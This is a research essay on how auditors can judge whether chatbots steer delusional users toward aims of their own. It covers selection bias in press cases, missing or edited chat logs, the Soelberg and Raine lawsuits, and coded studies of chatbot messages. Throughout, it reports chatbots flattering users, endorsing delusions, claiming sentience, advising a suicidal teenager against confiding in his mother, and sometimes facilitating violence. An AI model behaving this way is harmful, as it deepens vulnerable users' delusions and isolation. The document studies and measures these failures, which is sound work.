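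The same people can also appear in several studies. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from nineteen people found through the Human Line Project and media contacts. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages, also from nineteen people. The two papers share most of their authors and a method for labelling messages, so they almost certainly describe largely the same sample. Moore and colleagues say they interviewed many of the same participants for further work.

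Other research takes its cases from the news. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues examined 17 cases of psychosis in a 2025 preprint, all taken from articles published between April and June of that year, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Anyone who adds these 17 to the press cases counts them twice. Incident databases can also make cases hard to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* combines, in a single entry, OpenAI's estimate of hundreds of thousands of troubled users with *WIRED*'s reports of people who were hospitalised, got divorced or died.

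The overlap means there are fewer cases, but some of them are better documented. Journalists had investigated the events in some of the logs before they referred the users to Moore and colleagues, and their reporting confirmed what the logs described.

An auditor has to count users rather than reports, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If logs from five unrelated users each favoured an aim to isolate the user over sycophancy by 1.5 to 1, together they would favour it by about 7.6 to 1. Five reports about the same log would favour it by only 1.5 to 1.

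### How selection can imitate a shared aim

In March 2025 Hill began to receive emails from strangers who said that they had made a grand discovery with ChatGPT and that it had told them to write to her. She told The Verge that the discoveries differed but the stories were much the same, and that she was "the weird one" who wrote back. ChatGPT had described her to such users as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. Someone reading these emails could easily conclude that ChatGPT was using its users to get publicity.

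However, reporters' inboxes would look like this even if ChatGPT rarely told users to contact reporters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500,000 users fall into delusions and ChatGPT gives 2% of them, or 10,000 people, this advice. If 1% of those people write to a reporter and nobody else does, reporters receive 100 letters. Every letter mentions the advice, although 98% of the affected users never got it. If ChatGPT had advised only 0.2% of the users, reporters would receive 10 letters, and all of them would still mention the advice. Reporters therefore can't tell how common the advice is from the share of letters that mention it.

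More realistically, a few people write to reporters without being told to. If one in 10,000 of the other 490,000 users does so, reporters get 49 more letters, and 67% of all the letters contain the advice. The advice is still more than thirty times as common in the letters as among the users.

Each reporter also sees mainly the letters sent to them. Hill says ChatGPT gave people lists of reporters that included her name. If it named twenty journalists equally often, each could think from their own inbox that the chatbot had singled them out. Hayden Field, who interviewed Hill for The Verge, had been getting the same kinds of emails for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders also received a wave of puzzling emails that March.

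By contrast, Moore and colleagues, whose sample didn't come from a reporter's inbox, found that only two of their 19 participants felt a need to share their discoveries with authorities such as the media, security agencies or scientific institutions. This finding concerns the users' urge rather than the chatbot's advice, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But journalists had referred some of these participants, which should have made press contact more common in the sample.

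Hill's description also suggests a simpler explanation for why ChatGPT sends people to reporters than that it is seeking publicity. She says the user asks what to do with the discovery, ChatGPT suggests telling the world, the user asks how, and ChatGPT names some reporters. It also sends her people with ordinary consumer complaints after persuading them that their problem is a major story. A chatbot that flatters people about their discoveries would probably flatter them about their complaints too. To show that ChatGPT aims for publicity, an auditor would need to find it recommending the press to people who hadn't asked what to do next, and returning to the idea after they refused.

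Selection can also make chatbots appear to persist when users express doubt. Brooks told ChatGPT that he hadn't finished high school and asked how he could be making mathematical discoveries. It replied that this was probably why it was "great it's someone like you". Small thought that ChatGPT's claims about past lives were "absolutely insane". OPB reports that ChatGPT "doubled down", but presents her objection as a thought rather than a message. In both stories the chatbot seems to overcome a doubt. But if ChatGPT had dropped the subject when Brooks first objected, he would not have developed the delusion that he later described to a newspaper.

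This weakens otherwise good evidence. In the earlier invented example, persistence after an objection had a likelihood ratio of 10 (40 times in 100 with an isolating aim, 4 in 100 with sycophancy). If a conversation were 100 times as likely to become public when the chatbot persisted as when it did not, persistence would appear in about 99% of the published cases with the aim and 81% of those with sycophancy, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

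### The conversations that nobody reported

To correct for selection, an auditor needs to know how many conversations the known cases came from. The developers have published some estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages showed signs of three kinds of trouble. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

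| Estimate | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% of users active in a week; 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI: suicide | Users: explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Messages: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
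| Sharma and colleagues: reality distortion | Severe potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues: vulnerability | Evidence that the user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 conversations |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated from OpenAI's rates that, of roughly 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. These numbers can't be added together, because the categories overlap, or multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people return each week.

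OpenAI's system compares conversations with written descriptions of warning signs, which the company checked with outside clinicians. OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.066% of users, close to the published figure, and three quarters of them would be false alarms. OpenAI does not give the error rates needed to correct the estimate. It also cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with these, so an apparent rise or fall could come from a change in method.

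Even a perfect count of distressed users would include people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT and people it helped. OpenAI counted signs of the user's condition, but an auditor looking for goal-directed influence needs to know what the chatbot did.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to this, because they rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets a model analyse conversations without showing researchers the raw text. But they measured potential rather than actual harm, and privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. A delusion that grew over fifty chats would appear as fifty separate items, some perhaps quite mild. A high rating also doesn't show that the chatbot had an aim. One pattern they describe, for example, is a chatbot validating persecution stories in emphatic,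 sycophantic language.

Sharma and colleagues also report that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This finding comes from conversations on which users had submitted feedback, which is another selected sample, and they say the rise may reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average, so a search limited to complaints would have missed many of them.

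Both developers measured their own products. OpenAI consulted outside clinicians, and two of the Anthropic study's four authors worked at the University of Toronto, but no independent group has had access to the raw conversations to check either result. A developer that wanted a low number could get one in many ways, such as by defining "severe" more strictly.

The published cases are clearly a tiny fraction of all cases. The *Times* investigation found nearly 50 people, about one for every 11,000 users whom OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania in a single week. The comparison is rough, because the *Times* counted serious crises over many months and OpenAI counted possible signs in one week. But if ChatGPT had worsened a delusion in only 1% of the flagged users, that would be 5,600 people, and the *Times* would have found fewer than one in a hundred of them. We therefore can't infer from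 the published cases that such crises are rare, or what the unreported ones were like.

### What a single case can prove

Selection distorts how often a behavior appears in the known cases, but one authentic log is enough to show that the behavior occurs. If ChatGPT tells a user to write to Hill in one such log, then it sometimes does that, however unusual the user. The Raine log also shows that ChatGPT sometimes advises a suicidal teenager against confiding in his mother. Neither conclusion requires a comparison sample, and a developer can't refute either one by pointing to millions of harmless conversations.

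Goal-directed influence is harder to establish this way because the aim behind a message isn't visible. Anyone claiming to have found a case would need the full log and context that the five criteria call for, preferably from the developer's servers so that nobody could have edited them. The user would also need to have clearly resisted more than once.

A case from the University of California, San Francisco shows why the user's messages matter. A woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. According to UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026), ChatGPT told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Her logs show that it had also warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, and that she had urged it to use "magical realism energy"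 to "unlock" him. ChatGPT did make the claim about resurrection, but the idea of reaching him through a kind of fiction came at least partly from her. Someone who saw only the line about resurrection tools might conclude that the chatbot had lured a grieving sister into a fantasy.

Even a complete log can mislead if someone picked it out of a very large number. Suppose a chatbot that is merely sycophantic produces a log that looks convincingly like manipulation, with several changes of method after several objections, only once in 100,000 logs. Among 500,000 affected users with one log each, there would be about five such logs, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A reporter who found one could truthfully say that sycophancy almost never produces a conversation like this, even though sycophancy had produced this one.

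Replaying the conversation from each objection avoids this problem, because it produces new replies that nobody selected. If the log was a fluke, the chatbot would yield to the objection in most of the new replies. If it pursued the same goal by other means in most of them, the auditor would then test the remaining criteria, including in new conversations that offered no opening for the goal. A single case could pass all these tests and establish that a chatbot had steered someone towards a goal of its own. To estimate how often that happens, an auditor would need a random sample of other users' logs.

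## Which parts of a conversation are missing

An auditor who wants to replay a conversation starting at an objection needs everything that the user and the chatbot wrote before it. Few of the known cases include the full text. Some users delete chats or open second accounts, and others leave only videos of their screens. The developer often still has the missing part, but the family, the reporters and the auditor usually can't get it without the developer's help.

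### Deleted chats, second accounts and voice

A ChatGPT user can delete a conversation, or open a temporary chat that never enters the history. Only OpenAI can recover these conversations, and only until it erases them from its servers, normally after about 30 days.

A copyright case interrupted this routine for some months. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* describes an order of 13 May 2025 that made OpenAI keep even temporary chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that this duty ended on 26 September. If Adam Raine deleted a chat on 11 April, the day he died, OpenAI would have been due to erase it two days before the order. Anything that Stein-Erik Soelberg deleted between mid-April and his death in August should have survived.

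Some chats that should exist may have been deleted. The news organisations in the copyright case have since accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denies that it violated the court order, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. Even if the chats exist, outsiders may not see them. The sample that OpenAI had to hand over in that case left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

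Conversations on a second account are easier to recover, but their absence is harder to notice. In April 2026 a woman known in court as Jane Doe sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT user who she said was stalking her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, but in their *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI ensure that he had not created new ones. OpenAI can look for accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device, while a family that opens one account on a dead relative's phone may never learn of another. Some people also use ChatGPT without logging in, or discuss the same things with another company's chatbot, in which case no single developer has the whole record.

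A missing account mostly weakens evidence for the first criterion, that the same goal recurs across unrelated conversations. Suppose a chatbot brings up a user's mission from God in the first hour of what looks like a new account. Without transcripts from the old account, an auditor can't tell whether the chatbot introduced the mission or the user carried it over in a pasted summary.

Voice sessions usually leave a transcript in the user's history, and OpenAI may also hold the audio. The transcript keeps the words, apart from transcription errors, but loses the tone, so an objection made with a sarcastic "great" looks like agreement. If the user interrupts a spoken reply, the transcript may also contain sentences he never heard. An auditor studying how the chatbot responded to resistance in a spoken conversation may need the recording to recognise that resistance.

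### The dispute over Soelberg's logs

Almost everything the public knows about Soelberg's conversations comes from Soelberg himself. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. PhilSTAR Life counts more than 60 uploads to Instagram and YouTube in July 2025 alone. *The Wall Street Journal* found the videos by combing through his social media, according to Gizmodo. In the videos, ChatGPT tells him he isn't mentally ill, agrees that people are conspiring against him and says he has a divine purpose.

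It's impossible to say what share of the log the several hours of video show. Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months from early 2025, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a press release from Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate. A person can scroll in a minute through a conversation that took an hour to write, so the videos may cover far more of the log than the one or two per cent their length suggests.

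The record of Soelberg's conversations lacks both the beginning and the days before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Futurism reports that it is unclear when he started using ChatGPT, though he was talking about AI on Instagram by October 2024. Sources disagree on the date of the deaths. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* gives 3 August, with the police finding the bodies two days later, while Hagens Berman gives 5 August. The timestamps in a full log would show when his messages stopped.

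Collins and colleagues report that none of the public chats discusses Soelberg killing his mother or himself. This is weak evidence about what ChatGPT wrote in the last days before their deaths. Soelberg may never have raised the subject, or he may have raised it after his last video or in a chat he chose not to film, since a man planning a killing has an obvious reason not to post about it.

The lawyers for Adams's estate allege that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg speak to a mental health professional and never offered him an innocent explanation. A few hours of video cannot prove this, especially since Soelberg believed he was going through an awakening and had little reason to film a reply that told him to see a doctor. The allegation may still be true, since in one reply quoted by the lawyers for Soelberg's own estate, ChatGPT gave him a mock clinical report with a "Delusion Risk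 Score" of "Near zero".

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. Its lawyers wrote that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. Jay Edelson, who leads the legal team, told Courthouse News that the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", referring to ChatGPT helping users target people around them. He may be right, but he was predicting what the full chat history would show, and his client said it did not have it.

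In its statement to the press at the time, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, promised to review the filings and listed its safety improvements, but it gave no reason for withholding the logs. Privacy is a plausible reason, because Adams never used ChatGPT and her executor was asking for another person's conversations. But OpenAI has no general rule against showing a dead user's chats to a court, since it submitted Adam Raine's transcripts under seal in its own defence.

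Getting the logs then became slower for the estate. On 3 February 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Adams case with eleven others against OpenAI, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the bank and Adam's father opposed it. The judge also paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned one judge to them, and barred discovery motions in the meantime. Discovery is the stage in which each side must hand over relevant records, and a party that thinks the other side is withholding records files a motion to compel their release. During the pause, the bank could only discuss the problem with OpenAI, which the order required both sides to do in good faith.

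Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, had meanwhile sued in federal court on 29 December, with different lawyers. In March OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause her case because the state case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against Adams is a different question from whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. Legal Newsline adds that he rejected OpenAI's claim that the family was shopping for a favourable court. The two estates therefore need different parts of the same log. Lyons may also have the better claim to it, because she acts for the person who wrote the user's side of it.

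There is no public sign that either estate has received the logs. Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation* lists the federal case as active, now before Judge William Orrick, and its timeline contains only the complaint and Seeborg's ruling. OpenAI could have handed over the logs without the timeline showing it, since the parties to a lawsuit normally exchange such records in private.

The delay isn't technical. In the Jane Doe case, the judge told OpenAI to give the alleged stalker's chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Edelson also represents her. She was asking for protection from a living man, which gave the court a reason to hurry that is absent from both estates' cases.

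The missing messages also matter because the two estates disagree about where the delusions came from. The bank's lawyers write that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built on it. In their examples, when a blinking printer disturbs him, ChatGPT calls it a surveillance device, and when he says that his mother and her friend tried to poison him, ChatGPT makes this part of a larger plot. Lyons' lawyers agree that ChatGPT began by confirming his suspicions, but they write that "before long" it was "independently suggesting delusions". The first account describes extreme sycophancy, while the second comes closer to the fifth criterion, that the goal did not come from the user, the developer or a story. To choose between them, an auditor would have to find the first mention of each belief, which may be in the months that nobody filmed.

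### Branches and edited replies

ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with each message attached to the one before it. If a user edits an earlier prompt or asks for another answer to the same prompt, a new branch starts at that point. The app shows one branch at a time, with arrows for switching between them, so a screenshot captures only one branch.

Regenerating answers gives users another way to select what appears in a transcript, often without meaning to. Suppose a chatbot claims to be conscious in 5% of its replies to a certain question. A user who generates five versions of the answer has a 23% chance of getting at least one such claim, and with ten versions the chance is 40%. People tend to continue from the answer that interests them, which then affects the rest of the conversation. A screenshot of that conversation shows the chatbot claiming to be conscious when asked, but omits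 the nine other answers in which it made no such claim.

Branches can also produce false evidence of persistence, because the model receives only the branch it is continuing when it writes a reply. Suppose a user writes "stop criticising my brother", and the chatbot apologises. The user then goes back and replaces that message with "what else is wrong with him?", and the chatbot criticises the brother again. A reader who sorts these messages by time will see an objection, an apology and then renewed criticism. It looks as if the chatbot pretended to give way and then returned to its aim, but the model had not received the objection when it wrote the later criticism.

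A complete tree, by contrast, gives an auditor something close to a replay without running the chatbot again. Five answers to one prompt are five samples from nearly the same context. If the chatbot attacked the brother in one and defended him in four, the attack was probably due to chance. An edited prompt works like a small experiment, because the user has changed one thing and kept the rest, as the third criterion requires. The comparison isn't perfect, since the user may have switched models between attempts or asked for a shorter answer.

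ChatGPT's data export usually preserves all the branches of a conversation. A user can request it from the settings, and OpenAI sends a file in which each message has an identifier, a link to the message before it, links to any that follow and, in most cases, a time. The chatbot's messages are also labeled with the model, such as "gpt-4o". The export has usually come with a more readable web page that shows only the branch the user last had open. A lawyer or reporter who works from the web page may therefore miss other branches that are in the file.

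The export leaves out deleted and temporary chats, anything from other accounts, and generally the system prompt. The model label names the product rather than the exact snapshot, so an auditor can't tell from it which weights to use for a replay. The user can also alter the export before passing it on, which can be checked by comparing it with the developer's copy.

Character.AI users can change the record of a conversation by choosing among alternative replies or rewriting a character's reply. The new wording becomes part of the context, so the character's later replies build on text that the model didn't generate. After Sewell Setzer's mother sued, the company said that he had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, and that he had written the most graphic ones himself.

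The defendant making this claim has an interest in it, and an outsider would need the original replies and the times of the edits to check it. The claim also explains the most graphic replies but little about the affectionate ones. Still, it shows that even a log with no gaps can mislead readers about who wrote what. Where a user rewrote a reply, the rewritten words are not evidence of the chatbot's aims, and they make role-play completion a likelier explanation for whatever came next.

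### How much the missing part could change

An auditor who knows what share of the messages is missing can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of a behaviour across all of them. If a share *s* of the messages is available, and a share *r* of those shows the behaviour, then at least *s* × *r* of all the messages show it. At most *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) do, which assumes that every missing message shows it too.

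Suppose 70% of the messages survive and the chatbot flatters the user in 30% of those. The surviving flattering messages are then 21% of the whole log, so the true rate is 21% if none of the missing messages flatter the user and 51% if all of them do. The gap between these limits always equals the share of messages that are missing, here 30 percentage points, so collecting more transcripts with the same share missing doesn't narrow it.

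The limits are wide because they don't depend on why messages are missing. If 30% of the messages had been removed at random, the true rate would be close to the 30% found in the surviving messages. But people delete what embarrasses or incriminates them, open temporary chats for subjects they don't want the chatbot to bring up later, and film what supports their beliefs. If flattering messages were half as likely to survive as the others, because the user later found them humiliating, a surviving rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 46%.

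Missing messages can make a chatbot look better or worse than it was. A teenager who is afraid of his parents may delete the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him, which makes it look safer than it was. If a man who thinks he is a prophet films only the replies that agree with him, the chatbot may look more sycophantic than it was. An auditor has to work out which effect is more likely in each case, and the user's own words may help.

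For Soelberg, the limits are so wide that they are almost useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his videos show 5% of ChatGPT's messages to him and that 60% of those affirm a delusion. The true rate across all the messages could then be anywhere from 3% to 98%, depending on what the other 95% contain. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have the real figure for the share shown, because calculating it requires the total number of messages. OpenAI could publish that total without revealing what the conversations said.

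A log with a moderate number of messages missing can still be strong evidence. Suppose a user objected 20 times, 14 of those objections survive in the record, and after six of the 14 the chatbot kept pursuing the same end by other means. Even if it backed down in all six missing cases, it persisted after 30% of the objections. Under the invented figures used earlier, a merely sycophantic chatbot persists after 4% of objections. If the objections are independent, it would persist six or more times out of 20 in about one log in 10,000. An auditor could take this seriously without the missing messages, provided that nobody had picked the log out of thousands. But the auditor would have to know that there were 20 objections, and the user's history doesn't show whether any were deleted.

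### Resistance and the missing messages

Different gaps damage different criteria.

| Missing part | Who may still have it | Chance of recovery | Criterion most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted and temporary chats | The developer | Good for about a month, then poor unless a court has ordered preservation | 2 (means change after resistance) |
| Second accounts | The developer, or another company | Good, if someone connects the accounts | 1 (same end across unrelated conversations) |
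| Tone of a voice session | The developer | Depends on whether the audio survives | 2 |
| Abandoned branches | The user's export; the developer | Usually good | 2 and 3 (behaviour depends on serving the end) |
| Original wording of replies that a user edited | The developer | Depends on whether it stores old versions | 5 (source of the end) |
| Parts that a user did not film or copy | The user's account; the developer | Good with the password, poor without it unless the developer or a court helps | 2 and 5 |

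The second criterion appears most often in the table because one missing message between an objection and the last mention of the subject can change the result.

A gap in a transcript can also make a chatbot seem to adapt when it didn't. Suppose a chatbot praises a user on Monday for confiding only in it, and on Thursday warns him that his brother is jealous. Together, these look like two methods of isolating him. But if the user had called his brother jealous in a Wednesday chat that he later deleted, the chatbot was only repeating what he had said. If he had defended his brother in that chat instead, the warning would look much more like an attempt to isolate him.

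Soelberg's record contains an example. In a message that Hagens Berman reproduces, he tells ChatGPT that he "kept resisting" its statements that he was a cognitive genius with divine powers of observation. He adds that this is about God's glory, not his own genius. ChatGPT agrees that it is "not about glorifying self", then describes a thousand people walking down a street, only one of whom notices what is really there, and tells him, "That person is you."

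ChatGPT may have flattered him, met resistance, and then found a religious form of the same flattery that he would accept. In that case, it would have changed its method but kept its goal. Or it may simply have repeated what he had just said. The visible exchange fits the second explanation slightly better, because he was the first to mention God's glory, but a chatbot looking for a way past his modesty would have used that wording too.

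The firm's summary of the case leaves out the earlier exchanges, in which he says he resisted. Those would be much better evidence, because they would show whether ChatGPT met his resistance each time with a new reason why he was exceptional, or dropped the claim until he sought praise again. But he may have resisted only in his thoughts, as Micky Small apparently did, in which case ChatGPT had no objection to overcome.

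## What complete logs have shown

A few researchers and reporters have worked with far more than excerpts. Moore and colleagues collected chat histories from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and Allan Brooks gave *The New York Times* a transcript of more than a million words. Anyone with logs like these can count how often a chatbot flattered someone and read what came just before, but it is harder to find out why the chatbot did so.

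### Nineteen people's conversations

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, and five supplied only one conversation each.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours, which they call codes, 18 for chatbots and 10 for users. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they gave a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each message along with the three before it. The model scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7, or 9 for some codes, counted as a match.

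Seven of the researchers checked the labels by rating 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Three of them read each message. Gemini had labeled half of the messages as matches, and the other half were chosen at random. The table shows the results for some of the chatbot codes. Kappa measures agreement between Gemini and the majority of the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

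| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Gemini's matches that most raters confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.50 |
| Wrote about awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.24 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.25 |
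| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | 0.49 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Claimed a friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 1 of 6 | 0.03 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |
| Claimed a closer bond than other people had | 7.7% | 7 of 11 | 0.61 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | No matches in the sample | None |

The shares are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. The average participant's chatbot expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of its messages, but such messages make up more than a fifth of all chatbot messages, because the heaviest users tended to receive a higher share of them.

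Across all the codes, kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.613 among the human raters. Gemini also tended to find too many matches, which these averages don't show. In the 280 randomly chosen messages, it counted 49 matches, while the human majority counted 25. The 37.5% for grand significance looks especially doubtful. If raters had confirmed the same proportion of matches throughout the logs as in the sample, the rate would be nearer 12%, although 13 messages are far too few to correct it reliably.

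The last row is the most troubling for an audit. Explaining away contrary evidence is close to the second criterion, which is that the chatbot changes its means when the user resists. Gemini flagged 6,145 such messages in the logs, but the checked sample contained none that met the cutoff, so the check can't show whether any of the 6,145 were flagged correctly. The human raters also agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict.

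The paper says in one passage that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases after users expressed violent thoughts, but its introduction and a chart put the figure at about a third. The online summary by Moore and colleagues also gives 33.3%, and it gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence, so the 17% is probably the discouragement figure reported in the wrong place. The 33.3% is itself uncertain because it is based on 82 user messages, only two participants sent five or more of them, and raters confirmed just three of the ten messages in the sample that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence.

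Other figures in the paper conflict. It reports sycophancy in both "more than 80%" and "more than 70%" of chatbot messages, and gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot as both 19 and 15. Kappa for misrepresented abilities is 0.08 in the text and 0.25 in the table. The text lists the chatbot model as unknown for nine participants, but the table leaves it blank for eight, the same number Mehta and colleagues give.

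These logs are more complete than excerpts, but Moore and colleagues warn that they often don't cover a user's whole history. When a ChatGPT conversation branched, the researchers kept only one branch. They also left out messages that the export marks as hidden, which can include instructions and inserted context that influenced the replies. To protect the participants, they will not release the full logs, so outsiders can't easily check the labels or look for anything the 28 codes miss.

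The study also has no comparison group. A chatbot that praises people in 65% of its messages is sycophantic by any ordinary standard. But GPT-4o, which wrote most of the replies, may have praised people just as often when they were planning holidays. To find out whether it treated people with delusions differently, researchers would have to apply the same codes to logs from users who came to no harm.

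### Two results that look like an aim

Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. They compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through, where the number of messages left is half the total. The comparison therefore mainly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. The researchers acknowledge that romance may have prolonged those conversations or that long conversations may have turned romantic, so the finding does not establish that the chatbot used romance to keep people talking.

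The second result is that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Sycophancy and role-play both predict this, since a sycophantic chatbot returns what the user offers, and a chatbot playing a character in a love story would do the same. The comparison also exaggerates the chatbot's reaction, because the baseline is the average over all participants. Five of the 19 had chatbots that expressed romantic interest fewer than five times, so part of the 7.4 comes from differences between users.

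### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues used the same labels to study which side kept the delusions going. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages (59,822), and users did so in 15.3% of theirs (27,677). This doesn't mean that the chatbots led, because a user who states a belief once and then asks ten neutral questions about it can get ten answers that take the belief for granted.

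The study distinguishes four ways one delusional message can make a later one more likely. The chatbot may reinforce the user's belief or mirror what the user has just written. The user may become entrenched in a belief after stating it, and the chatbot may stay consistent with what it has already written.

In the statistical model, each delusional message gives later messages a push that fades from turn to turn. For each pathway, the model keeps a running total of influence, *z*, and updates it every turn:

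*z*(new) = e^(−λ) × (*z*(old) + *u*)

Here *u* is 1 if the latest message on that pathway endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets how fast the influence fades. The running total starts again from zero in each new conversation. The model then predicts the chatbot's next message from two of the pathways:

log-odds of a delusional reply = α + β₁ × *z*(from the user) + β₂ × *z*(from the chatbot itself)

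The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The baseline, α, differs between participants, and each β is the strength of one pathway. A matching equation predicts the user's next message.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in messages by the influenced party | Effect of one delusional message on the odds of the next | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
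|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | × 1.8 | 0.25 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 | × 2.6 | 1.08 |

The fourth column follows from the strengths and the decay rates. The user's influence on the chatbot has the largest coefficient, but it fades so fast that its effect on the next reply is only slightly larger than the chatbot's effect on the user. That coefficient is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero, contrary to the statement in the paper's text that all four intervals exclude it. The estimate for the chatbot's influence on itself is much more precise, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.41.

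Over time, the chatbot's influence on itself was the dominant pathway. For about a quarter of the messages, the chatbot's earlier text multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven. Under the average estimates, a chatbot that has written nothing delusional has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next message. That chance rises to about 17% after one delusional message of its own and to 60% after five in a row, even if the user has endorsed no delusions in the meantime.

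Mehta and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the text most likely to come next, and people seldom contradict what they have just said. Once a chatbot has told a user he is a genius, that claim is part of the context for its next reply, so the reply is likely to be consistent with it.

A chatbot can therefore persist after an objection because it is continuing its own earlier text. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot persisted after 40 in 100 objections if it aimed to isolate the user, and after 4 in 100 if it was only sycophantic. If its own earlier remarks about the brother raised the 4 to 20, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2. Persistence late in a long conversation is thus weaker evidence of such an aim than persistence near the start, when there is less text to continue.

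### Prediction and cause

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. In this one-way version, the chatbot can echo a person's delusions but not affect them. It fit the data much worse. Twice the gap in log-likelihood, the standard measure of the difference, was 3,008. With three parameters removed, a value above about 16 should arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

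The result shows that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for what the user wrote before. Economists call this Granger causality, and Mehta and colleagues note that it doesn't prove causation. For example, a user who is becoming manic may move a conversation towards cosmic themes, and the chatbot, which answers within seconds, may put the delusion into words before the user does. The chatbot's message would then predict the user's next one without having caused it.

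The topic can have a similar effect. For example, two parties may both produce delusional messages while discussing faster-than-light travel and stop when they turn to dinner. The labelling may also add to the apparent influence, because Gemini read each message together with the three before it. A delusional message could lead Gemini to label an innocent reply as delusional, and this error would look like influence from one message to the next.

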